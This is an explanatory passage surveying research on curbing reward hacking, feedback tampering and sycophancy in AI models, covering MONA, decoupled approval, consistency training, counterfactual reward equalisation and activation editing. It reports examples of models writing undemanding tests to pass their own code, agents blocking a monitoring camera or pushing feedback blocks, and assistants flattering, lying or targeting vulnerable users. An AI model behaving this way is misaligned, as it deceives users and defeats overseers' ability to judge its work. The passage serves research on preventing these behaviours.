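A developer can avoid simulating a user by having an overseer judge each reply as soon as the assistant writes it and ignoring everything that happens afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training, which they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It cuts the causal paths that run through later steps, whereas the path-specific objective in Farquhar's 2022 paper cut those that run through a delicate state. The order of the steps is usually clear, so nobody has to decide where informing ends and manipulating begins, or guess what the user would have thought after a different reply.

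### What still earns reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the reward for its present step plus the expected rewards for all later steps. The agent can therefore learn to use one step to set up a reward that it collects later. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would reject. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step reward hacking when it needs at least two steps, none of which would have been enough alone.

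At each step *i*, a MONA agent maximises only

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, and *r* with superscript *I* is the immediate reward. The term with superscript *A* is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer predicts the action's consequences when giving approval, but must do so without observing them.

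Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive over the state its action directly affects, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over all of them. The proof uses the graphical test described earlier. Later rewards don't count towards the present decision, so no path of arrows runs through a later state to anything the agent gains from.

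In a chat, a step is one reply. Suppose a user is wondering whether to take a job, and the assistant can open in one of three ways. The numbers are invented.

| Opening reply | Rating of this reply | Expected rating of the next | Sum of ratings | Overseer's approval | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the user needs from a job | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Guesses, and gives advice at once | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
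| Tells the user not to trust their friends' opinions | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favours the remark that turns the user against their friends, because a user who has stopped listening to friends will rate the assistant's next piece of advice higher. Training on the present rating alone favours the guess, while MONA favours the question because the overseer can see that it will lead to better advice. But if the overseer mistakenly gave the remark about friends an approval of 0.4, the remark would score 0.9 and MONA would favour it instead.

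In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, part of the reward for harmful nudges came from the user's later ratings, and the same change would have removed that part. It would have changed much less at Meta, where the reward model predicted hearts for one reply at a time. That training already ignored later turns, and the assistant still learned its gushing goodbyes. MONA is most useful to developers who train on whole conversations.

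Judging each reply before its consequences are known can't stop an assistant from flattering someone within a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of this limit. Their theorem leaves the agent with a control incentive over the approval itself, so it gains by making the judge think that a reply will turn out well. A false booking confirmation and a lie about 8K resolution each fit into one message. They recommend combining MONA with better ways of judging single steps, and making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. That is easy enough with a two-line answer, but much harder with a long report that took the assistant all afternoon.

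### The test-writing experiment

Something similar to preparing the user happens when an assistant helps to set the standard for judging its later work. In the paper's main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, solved small Python programming problems in two steps:

1. It wrote ten tests for the problem. A fixed language model scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered.
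2. It wrote a program. The score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

The researchers trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained ten times with each method. The methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the tests that came before it.

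With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but undemanding. Its programs passed them, so its reward rose, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests it never saw. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs. MONA models also tried undemanding tests during training, but they got no extra reward for them and so didn't learn to write them regularly.

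The approval here was crude because it ignored test coverage, which is what the ordinary agent exploited. This result is the best evidence that an overseer can prevent a multi-step trick without detecting it. However, the task had only two steps, and the researchers suspect that the unusual prompts affected what the model explored. The model could also still have cheated within the second step by writing a program that passed only the listed tests.

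### Approval that peeks at the outcome

Reward hacking can return if an overseer lets another model finish the task and uses the final score as approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a second experiment, where an agent prepared loan applications for a decision that was not supposed to depend on the applicant's nationality. A frozen model, which training no longer changed, made the decisions, and the reward for those decisions served as approval for the preparation. Reward hacking returned, and nationality again affected the decisions. The agent couldn't coordinate with its future self, but it could still gain by influencing the frozen model.

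In a chat, a simulated user would take the place of the frozen model. If approval depends on what the simulated user does next, the assistant benefits from any reply that influences the simulated user, whether or not an overseer would have approved of that reply before seeing its effect.

The paper lists six ways to arrive at approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The second column applies them to a conversation.

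| Source of approval | What the overseer would ask about a reply |
|---|---|
| Predicting how the overseer would finish the task | Could I take over from here and help this user? |
| Predicting the value of the step if the agent carries on | Does this look like a useful step? |
| Asking a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | What do the forecasters expect it to lead to? |
| Finishing the task in a simulator | How does it turn out if I continue the conversation with a simulated user? |
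| Letting the agent finish in a simulator | How does it turn out if the assistant continues? |
| Letting the agent finish for real | How did the user rate the rest of the conversation? |

The last option is ordinary reinforcement learning. The test-writing experiment used the second, which the researchers expect will often be the right choice. Using a market to answer the question is riskier than it sounds, because traders who notice a trick that will earn a high reward have an incentive to bet on it but not to mention that the overseer would object.

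More accurate foresight isn't necessarily safer either. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy can expect, MONA finds a policy as good as that one. They offer this as reassurance about performance, but "best" means best by the task's own reward. If that reward is flawed, the best policy may include the hack. In the job example, the overseer has to predict what will help the user, because an overseer who accurately predicted the user's later ratings would restore the reward for turning the user against their friends.

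Limiting an agent to steps whose purpose the overseer can understand also reduces performance. The paper's example is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder but was brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. For that reason, the researchers recommended MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't follow, not for the systems of early 2025. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise predicts that myopic training with approval will considerably reduce opportunities to game a reward, with some loss of performance. It also warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

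A follow-up paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), tested MONA with approval that comes from a trained model. It used the original paper's third task, a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn double by blocking the camera that watches the hole. In the original data, which Heath re-examined, ordinary training ended with the agent blocking the camera in 91.5% of runs. With MONA and perfect approval, the agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with the output of two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

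That is hard to call safe, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Heath makes the same point, and adds that these were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Another problem with the design is that someone had to label examples of hacking to train the second classifier, whereas MONA is attractive because it should work when nobody can recognise the hack.

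### Rating a reply that nobody sent

An older method is designed to protect the judgment itself. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and could raise its ratings by making the user easier to satisfy. In the paper's method, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks for approval of the other.

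Suppose the action it carries out shifts the overseer's feedback by some amount *c*, and that the shift is the same whichever action the overseer is judging. The average change that training makes to the policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

where δ(*k*) is the overseer's honest approval of *k*, and ∇ log π(*k*) is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make *k* more likely. Because the agent drew the two actions independently, the second term splits into a product. Its last factor is always zero, since making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The distortion therefore drops out, and the policy changes as if the feedback had been honest.

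For an assistant, decoupled approval would mean drafting two replies, sending one and asking the user to rate the other. Say half of all drafts flatter the user, and being sent a flattering reply makes the user rate 0.2 points more generously. Ordinary training gives that 0.2 bonus to the flattering reply. With decoupled approval, flattering and plain drafts each get an average bonus of 0.1, because the sent reply that affects the user's mood is independent of the draft being rated, so flattery gains no advantage from that mood.

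Conversation breaks the assumption that the shift is the same for every draft. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, and name "self-aggrandizing actions" as the exception, meaning actions that raise the feedback for themselves in particular. Replies do this in at least two ways. The user has to read the second draft to rate it, so any flattery in that draft affects them as they read. And a user who has just been told, falsely, that television X has 8K resolution will prefer a second draft that recommends X to one that recommends Y, so an assistant that usually names X would keep getting feedback that favors naming X. Judging an unsent reply is also harder, because the user has to imagine how the conversation would have gone.

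In the experiments, agents gathered apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two movable blocks recorded the feedback agents received, so they could tamper with it by pushing the blocks. The two approval methods each had two versions, which used different learning algorithms.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
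| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Feedback that the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from judging each action on its own, before any decoupling. The agents with plain approval didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered whenever they came across them on their way to the apples. An assistant always encounters its rater if the user does the rating, since the user reads every reply. Judging one step at a time would therefore probably protect against tampering less well in a chat than it did in this task. The approval also came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't test how well people would judge.

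### Hindsight against foresight

Liang and colleagues object to MONA's reliance on someone's forecast. They point out that a reply can distort a separate evaluator's predictions as well as the user's, since the evaluator's beliefs also depend on what the assistant wrote. They therefore want the evaluator to see an outcome before judging the reply.

Farquhar and colleagues answer that judging replies in hindsight fixes a single-step problem but lets multi-step problems return, as happened in the loan experiment. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to rely on foresight and address single-step deception in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking.

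The television example shows both dangers. A trusting rater who judges the reply in advance prefers the lie about X, and judging after the outcome is known corrects that. But a rater who judges in hindsight still rewards the assistant for adding an invented shortage to an honest recommendation. An overseer who knew the stock level would reject that reply, even if the outcome was good.

The choice depends on whether the developer worries more about raters believing false claims or about the assistant getting good results by bad means. For current assistants, there is more evidence for the first worry. The lies and omissions in the experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues mostly worked within a reply or two, and a rater who saw an honest account of the result would have caught many of them. The case for foresight gets stronger as assistants take on longer tasks and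 gain more ways to affect the results people judge them by.

Neither paper tests a middle course, in which the overseer sees facts that the reply could not change, such as the specification sheet, the stock list or the booking tool's error message, but doesn't see what the user did next. Those facts would expose the lie about X and the invented shortage, and the assistant would gain nothing by steering the shopper's decision. This works only where such facts exist, so it wouldn't help an overseer who has to judge advice about leaving a marriage. Access to the facts isn't enough either, since the judge that filtered Williams and colleagues' booking conversations could see the hidden error and still missed much of the steering.

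### Who should approve?

A robot can describe what it is about to do and wait for a verdict before it moves. Uesato and colleagues use a scheme like this to explain why their method works. A chat assistant can't do the same with its user, because showing the user a proposed reply is the same as sending it, and the reply affects the user before they can approve it. Someone other than the user therefore has to judge the reply if it is to be judged before it affects them.

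A third party who has never talked to the assistant has other advantages as a judge. They haven't grown lenient over ten turns of friendly conversation, and praise for someone else's business plan has little effect on them. They can still believe a confident falsehood, and if one model approves every reply, the assistant can learn that model's blind spots. Their main disadvantage is that they don't know the user.

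Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much information about the user changes safety ratings of advice on health and money. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions that anybody might ask, then had another model rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, the model rated the answers about 5 ("safe"). When it also had a profile of a highly vulnerable user, with several compounding problems such as debt, illness and isolation, it rated the same answers about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, the scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

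An approver who knows nothing about the user would therefore approve advice that is fine for most people but bad for those with the least room for error. The exact figures depend on the judge model, which the researchers didn't validate against human experts, but the drop appeared with all three assistants and in both subjects.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap by supplying the missing details themselves. They added up to five facts about the user to each question, chosen either by what people said they would be likely to mention or by what professionals thought most relevant to safety. Neither way of choosing the facts closed the gap.

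*PersonaCUABench* (2026) suggests that outsiders also struggle to judge whether a job was done well for a particular person. It tests AI agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different needs. The simulated user knew the full need behind each request, while two human annotators and a separate judge model rated the results from outside the conversation. The simulated user's rating was better at telling successes from failures. On 22 tasks, the annotators' ratings were within a point of the simulated user's for nearly 80% of results at delivery, but for only about 65% once the simulated user had checked the work.

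The obvious remedy is to give the approver a profile of the user. A human approver might use it sensibly, but reading a profile for every reply would be slow and would expose a lot of private information. A model would be faster but worse at judging which details are relevant. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged whether a user's attribute was relevant to a request, for 3,973 attribute-request pairs. They marked about 20% as relevant, while model judges marked 40 to 60%. A model approver might therefore reward an assistant for bringing up irrelevant personal details, such as a user's divorce or diet when the question is about printers.

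A profile can also bring back the bias the third party was meant to avoid. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that the context of long conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's views, and a model acting as approver could do the same. A developer could give the approver the user's circumstances, such as their income, their illness and what they asked for at the start, and leave out their opinions and the rest of the transcript. The assistant then couldn't raise its score by changing what the user wants partway through the conversation. But the approver would still judge replies by the user's first request, even if the user had changed their mind for good reasons.

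## Can the assistant be made insensitive to what it should not exploit?

A developer who hides a user's opinions from the approver could go further and train the assistant to write the same reply whatever those opinions are. A path-specific objective addresses the path from the reply, through changes in the user's mood and beliefs, to the rating. This training cuts an earlier path, from the user's opinions, status or vulnerability to the reply. The assistant that encouraged harm among 2% of its therapy users needed that earlier path to identify them. Cutting it doesn't remove the incentive to flatter, because flattery still earns better ratings from people who like it, but the assistant can no longer target those people.

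### Running the counterfactual

A developer can find out what the assistant would have written to a different user by editing the prompt and running the model again. The first run doesn't affect the second, and the developer can sample replies to both prompts as often as necessary. By contrast, the developer has to imagine how a user would have felt after a different reply.

Running the second prompt works much better than asking the model to imagine it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Adding the person's race and gender moved the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.34 in Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 in GPT-4.1. Asking the models to answer as if they didn't know the race and gender moved the log-odds even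 further from those the models gave without that information, by 5.46 and 9.24.

They also wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, with an account from each party. They included both accounts in every prompt and swapped only the labels "my side" and "their side". Both models leaned heavily towards whichever party was the user. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it leaned against the user instead.

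It worked better to show each model the verdict of a copy of itself that had seen neutral labels. Both models usually adopted the blind verdict, and their bias shrank. Some bias remained because GPT-4.1 adopted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The models rarely consulted a blind copy unprompted, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed.

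### Measuring the difference

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn paired prompts into a score for sycophancy. One of their sources is a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers add a sentence to each post. In one version it is "I'm certain OP is the asshole" (OP is the original poster), and in the other it is "I'm certain OP is not the asshole". Neither sentence adds a fact about the conflict. The score is

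$$S=\log_{10}\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{user suggests guilty})+\tau}{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{user suggests not guilty})+\tau}$$

where each *P* is the share of posts on which the model finds the poster guilty, and τ is a millionth, which prevents division by zero. A model that finds 60% of posters guilty after the first sentence and 30% after the second scores 0.30. A model that ignores the sentence scores 0, and one that tends to contradict the user scores below 0.

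Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 items from each of three sources, wording the user's view in twelve ways. On the Reddit posts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, or ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. On contested yes-or-no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below 0. Certainty generally increased the effect, and instructions beginning "Consider that" produced the largest scores.

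Mistral averaged 1.35 when choosing the better of two answers, but one wording that scored 5.97 inflates this average. With 500 items, a score can exceed 2.7 only if the model never chose answer A after the user argued against it. In that case, the arbitrary value of τ determines most of the score.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic gave erratic results again, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. A longer prompt worked better. It included ten worked examples and asked the model to consider five questions, including what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. Most scores on the contested questions fell close to 0, although Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37 when the user sounded certain and Claude Haiku overcorrected to −0.37.

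Because the score compares averages, it can miss large effects on individual posts. A model that moves towards the user's view on half the posts and away on the other half scores 0. A model that finds everyone guilty also scores 0, but Bhalla and Gligorić checked for this and found that the models' answers still varied. Claude Sonnet also still changed its answers when the prompt contained explicit evidence.

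### Training on pairs

Consistency training is meant to build this insensitivity into the model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two versions at Google DeepMind. Both start with a *clean* prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and a *wrapped* prompt, which is the same prompt with an added remark like "I like answer A", where A is wrong.

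In the first version, the model answers the clean prompt, and the developer trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. The second version uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Training makes the activations for the wrapped prompt more like those for the clean prompt, over the text that both prompts end with. In both versions the targets come from the model itself, so nobody has to write ideal replies.

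The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong answer.

| Model | Before training | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Accuracy on questions without a remark from the user barely changed in most cases, though matching activations lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2.5 points. Gemini, the strongest model, started with the least sycophancy and improved the least.

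Training a model to match whole clean answers can also make it less likely to disclose the influence of the user's opinion, because clean answers never mention that opinion. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that two open models mentioned the user's cue less often after training, even when it had changed their answer. This would make the influence harder for a monitor to spot.

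Their alternative matches only how often the model does something. Suppose it picks the user's wrong answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. Each reply to the prompt with the cue then gets the reward

$$-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

where *p* is 0.40, *p* with the subscript "ref" is 0.05, and *T* is 1 if the reply picks the user's answer and 0 if it doesn't. A reply that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets 0.35 × 0.40 = +0.14. As the two rates converge, both rewards shrink to 0. The wording is free to vary, so a model can acknowledge the user's opinion and still disagree with it. In the experiments this mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention the cue. It needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for answer matching, but it took 128 sampled replies to each version of each question.

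### Equalising rewards

Most conversations have no single answer to count, so *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares rewards for open-ended replies instead. Its prompts differ only in a person's race (black or white) or gender (female or male).

The obvious method is to penalise any gap between the average rewards for replies to the two prompts, but the reward model reacts to the prompt as well as the reply. When Demir and colleagues gave it identical replies under both prompts, it scored them about 0.24 higher on average under the white or male prompt. It also scored replies slightly higher under the prompt that had produced them, so ordinary training rewards a model for tailoring its replies to each group.

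Their best method therefore scores both sets of replies under the same prompt. Let *x* and *x*′ be the two prompts, *y* and *y*′ the replies to them, and τ a rule that swaps words such as "she" and "he" (it has nothing to do with the τ in SWAY). Training keeps the usual reward and adds a penalty proportional to

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

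In the first bracket, the reward model scores the replies written for a woman and those written for a man as though both were for the woman. In the second, it scores both as though they were for the man. Because each bracket uses the same prompt for both sets of replies, any constant bonus for one prompt cancels.

A hypothetical version of Mateo's case shows why this matters for targeting. Suppose a gameable Mateo rates encouragement to dominate his staff 0.9 and honest advice 0.3, while an independent Mateo rates the encouragement 0.3 and the honest advice 0.9.

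| What the assistant does | Gap when each reply is scored under its own prompt | Gap when both are scored under the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages only the gameable Mateo | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gives both honest advice | 0.6 | 0 |
| Encourages both | 0.6 | 0 |

The obvious method would favour the assistant that targets, because it pleases both men equally. Scoring under the same prompt reveals the difference in treatment, but the penalty must still be heavy enough to outweigh the higher ratings that targeting earns. The penalty also doesn't determine whether the assistant should be honest with both men or encourage both.

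Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs from public collections of user requests, health questions and facts about well-known people. A language model labelled each pair under a policy written with domain experts. In 1,737 pairs the difference shouldn't affect the reply, in 379 it should, and in 466 either treatment is acceptable. They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, on conversations that never mentioned people, and the result was nearly even-handed but not very helpful. They then trained it on the 1,737 pairs where the difference shouldn't affect the reply.

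Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but less even-handed. The model trained this way had the largest gap on a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, and the lowest marks from a panel of judge models used to assess unwarranted differences in advice, tone and assumed ability. Scoring under the same prompt produced the best marks and similar helpfulness. But every method Demir and colleagues tried only slowed the growth of bias. Agreement among the judge models was also only moderate after correcting for chance, so small differences in their marks mean little.

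One of the weaker methods made the model's word-by-word predictions similar under the two prompts, and it did well on the yes-or-no test but badly in free writing. When asked about the role of a "male change management executive", a model trained this way described an ordinary management job. For a female one, it described someone who champions gender inclusion. The two replies began alike and then diverged, so a test of one-word answers would have missed the difference.

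Nobody has yet shown that the method works for opinions or vulnerabilities. A word list is enough to swap pronouns, but not to turn advice for a frightened person into the same advice for a calm one.

### Letting evidence through

An assistant could pass any test for sycophancy by never changing its mind. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, therefore test both resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence. A user's disagreement may be either pressure or evidence, so they invented puzzles in which the prompt states how reliable the user is.

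Each puzzle has a hidden yes-or-no fact and clues of known strength. Suppose the clues make "yes" three times as likely as "no", so the probability of "yes" is 75%. A user who is right nine times in ten then insists on "no". The odds of "yes" fall from 3 to 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, a probability of 25%, so the model should change its answer. If the user is right only half the time, the insistence carries no information and the model should keep its answer.

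Left alone, Qwen2.5-7B gave in to pressure without evidence in 77% of cases, and the 3-billion-parameter version in 91%. Yang and Yeung's remedy works inside the network:

1. They look for the place where the model settles on its answer. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, copying activations at layer 24 of 28 from a run with the opposite answer flipped the decision 95% of the time.
2. They write a second prompt without the pressure but with all the evidence, run the model on it, and record the activations in layers 24 to 27.
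3. They run the model on the original prompt and hold those layers at the recorded values.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B passed each half of the test.

| Method | Resists pressure | Updates on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Constant push against sycophancy | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuning to resist, with no examples of updating | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Holding the layers, with two runs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
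| The same method compressed into one run | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Fine-tuning for resistance alone produced a model that almost never changed its answer for any reason. It would have looked perfect on a measure of sycophancy that tested only resistance.

The perfect score for two runs is less impressive than it looks, because copying activations from a run without pressure also copies that run's answer. A developer who can write the second prompt could use the answer to that prompt directly, as Christian and Mazor do with their blind copy. Yang and Yeung therefore present the result as an upper limit. A company would prefer the compressed version, which uses a small trained module instead of a second prompt, but in a test of only 50 cases it still failed to resist pressure about a quarter of the time. The second prompt supplies information that the module couldn't recover from the first.

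The two-run method also reached 1.00 on both measures with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the three models had given in to pressure 58 to 90% of the time, and the method stopped them from giving in at all. The models were less reliable at updating their answers on these questions. When a reliable correction competed with a user pushing another wrong answer, Qwen followed the correction 84% of the time, up from 62%, and Mistral did so 68% of the time, up from 57%.

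All of this depends on being able to delete the pressure from a prompt and keep the evidence. Separating reasons from pressure is easier in a prompt than in the user's beliefs, because a developer can see and edit a prompt. But a user who writes "my doctor was adamant that I stop taking it" puts evidence and pressure in the same clause. Yang and Yeung accept that the method will correct too much or too little when the two are entangled.

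### Which differences may matter?

Most of what an assistant knows about a user could improve its advice. An assistant insensitive to vulnerability would give everyone the answers that Kempermann and colleagues' judge found somewhat unsafe for highly vulnerable users. Making an assistant insensitive to those users' debt or illness would stop it from exploiting these facts, but would also stop a well-behaved assistant from considering them in its advice.

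Personalization also causes harm. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without a user's profile and stored memories. On average, the personal information worsened scores for irrelevant personal references by 45.9%, narrowed recommendations by 41.7%, and sycophancy by 61.7%.

Their test for narrowed recommendations handles relevance more carefully than requiring identical replies would. They combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice, listed about 20 possible suggestions for each request, and marked which would be useful to each user. They could then look for useful suggestions that a model left out for people of a certain age, gender or income. The test allows a model to recommend different things to different people as long as the differences reflect what is useful to them, which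 somebody still has to decide.

Demir and colleagues had to make the same kind of decision for every pair. They treat cooking instructions as a case where race shouldn't matter, a request for notable female filmmakers as one where gender must, and advice before a blind date as one where either approach is fine. They call these labels contestable and are withholding their scoring rubrics to avoid presenting them as the truth. When they trained on a mixture of pairs and applied the penalty only where the difference shouldn't matter, the model kept the quality of its replies on pairs where the difference should matter. But it answered fewer questions correctly on a separate test of when groups should be treated differently, and its gap on yes-or-no decisions grew as large as under ordinary training.

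A developer can make the choice less drastic by holding only part of the reply constant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that, in judgments of interpersonal conflicts, personal information made nine models more emotionally supportive and more indirect but didn't systematically change whom they blamed. Many people would accept that combination. Matching rates, as Imran and colleagues do, could keep the verdict constant while letting the warmth vary, although a user may interpret warmth as agreement.

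Sometimes a trait should change the advice in only one direction. When Jiang and colleagues' airline customer mentioned being short of money, that was a good reason to recommend the $420 refund more firmly, but a very bad reason to recommend the $150 voucher. Making the reply independent of the customer's finances would prevent both responses. Imran and colleagues' method allows a target other than an average, such as the lowest rate found across several versions of a prompt. Although they haven't tested this use, a developer could reduce the rate of voucher recommendations for all customers to the lowest rate found for any of them. This would block the exploitation while still letting the assistant explain why the refund matters more to a customer who is short of money.

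### Cues that nobody varied

Training on pairs covers the cues a developer puts in them, and perhaps some similar ones. Imran and colleagues trained their models on a single cue, an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on five others. In Llama 3.1 8B, answer matching and rate matching reduced the average influence of the unfamiliar cues by about the same amount. In GPT OSS 20B, only rate matching did. Answer matching made that model more susceptible to the only cue that was spread over several turns of conversation, which is the closest of the six to how people use an assistant.

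An assistant can also learn to respond to a cue that no developer would think to vary. In Williams and colleagues' colour experiment, a preference for red identified the gameable users. A developer who had tested pairs of prompts that differed in wealth, anxiety and political opinion would have missed it. Even when developers know about an effect, they may not know which cue causes it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared each user's profile with one chosen to differ in age, gender, occupation, politics and race or ethnicity at the same time. The extra sycophancy they found could therefore come from any of these differences or from something else in the profile.

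Editing gets harder as a conversation goes on. A frightened user and a calm one ask different follow-up questions, so a developer who changes the first message from frightened to calm has to rewrite the later ones too. The developer then has to guess how a calm user would have reacted, and avoiding such guesses was the main advantage of paired prompts.

### Treating everyone alike

In the television example, the assistant that recommends set X whatever the facts is completely insensitive to its user, because it tells everyone the same lie, whether they are rich or poor, anxious or calm. Meta's assistant could likewise have learned to say goodbye too often without any information about the person it was talking to.

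Insensitivity does help when only a minority can be exploited. Suppose a share *p* of users are gameable, a harmful reply gains *g* in rating from each of them, and it loses *l* with each of the others. An assistant that has to treat everyone the same then gains from the harmful reply only if

$$p\,g>(1-p)\,l$$

With *p* at 2%, *g* would have to be more than 49 times *l*. This strongly protects users like the gameable Mateo, but it doesn't protect users in the booking setting, where nobody can see the error and *p* is close to 1.

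Consistency training can make a shared fault worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first trained open models on arithmetic exchanges in which the user's answer was always right and the assistant confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. Further training to match activations between clean and wrapped prompts raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points. Training to match answers raised it by 10.0, though this result varied a lot between runs.

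Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Google DeepMind's results to how the models behaved before matching. In their account, matching spread the behaviour that models already showed on clean prompts, which was usually good in Irpan and colleagues' models but sycophantic in Africa and Mani's. Irpan and colleagues also warn that their own method can spread existing bad behaviour. Africa and Mani's other consistency methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models trained only to predict text, but had almost no net effect on versions that the developer had already trained to follow instructions.

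They advise developers to deal with sycophancy before training for consistency. This advice is hard to apply to an assistant that learns from user feedback. If consistency training comes after the feedback, it may entrench any flattery the assistant has learned. If it comes first, the feedback may undo it, since the model that Demir and colleagues started with was even-handed until reinforcement learning rewarded it for treating people differently.

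## If the incentive is removed, does the manipulation stop?

A causal diagram can show that training no longer rewards an assistant for changing its user's mood or beliefs, but not that the assistant has stopped changing them. A control incentive is a property of the best policy under an objective, and a real network isn't that policy. The network may have learned to flatter before the developer introduced the objective, and its replies may change people in ways that training doesn't reward.

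If manipulation has to be intentional, as in the definition that Ward and colleagues mention, an assistant without a control incentive can't manipulate anyone, whatever it writes. But if its praise leads someone to make a bad investment, that person loses as much money as if the manipulation had been intentional, so the effects on people matter too.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the difference in a simulated recommender system, which they took from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step:

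1. The simulation draws some users, with the more loyal types coming up more often.
2. The recommender picks a type of article for each of them.
3. Each user clicks with a probability that depends on their current interest in that type, and every click earns a reward of 1.
4. Users who click become more loyal, and users become slightly more interested in whatever they were shown.

The recommenders are small neural networks that learn to predict what users like. The simulation runs a population of them in 20 environments for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps, copies of the best scorers replace the worst. This selection favours recommenders that have made their users' tastes more predictable.

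The path-specific version changes the score that decides which recommenders survive. It counts the clicks users would have made if their tastes had followed a default, and the team tried all three kinds of default described earlier:

| Default | Tastes used in the score |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy | What users would like if a recommender had been choosing articles at random |
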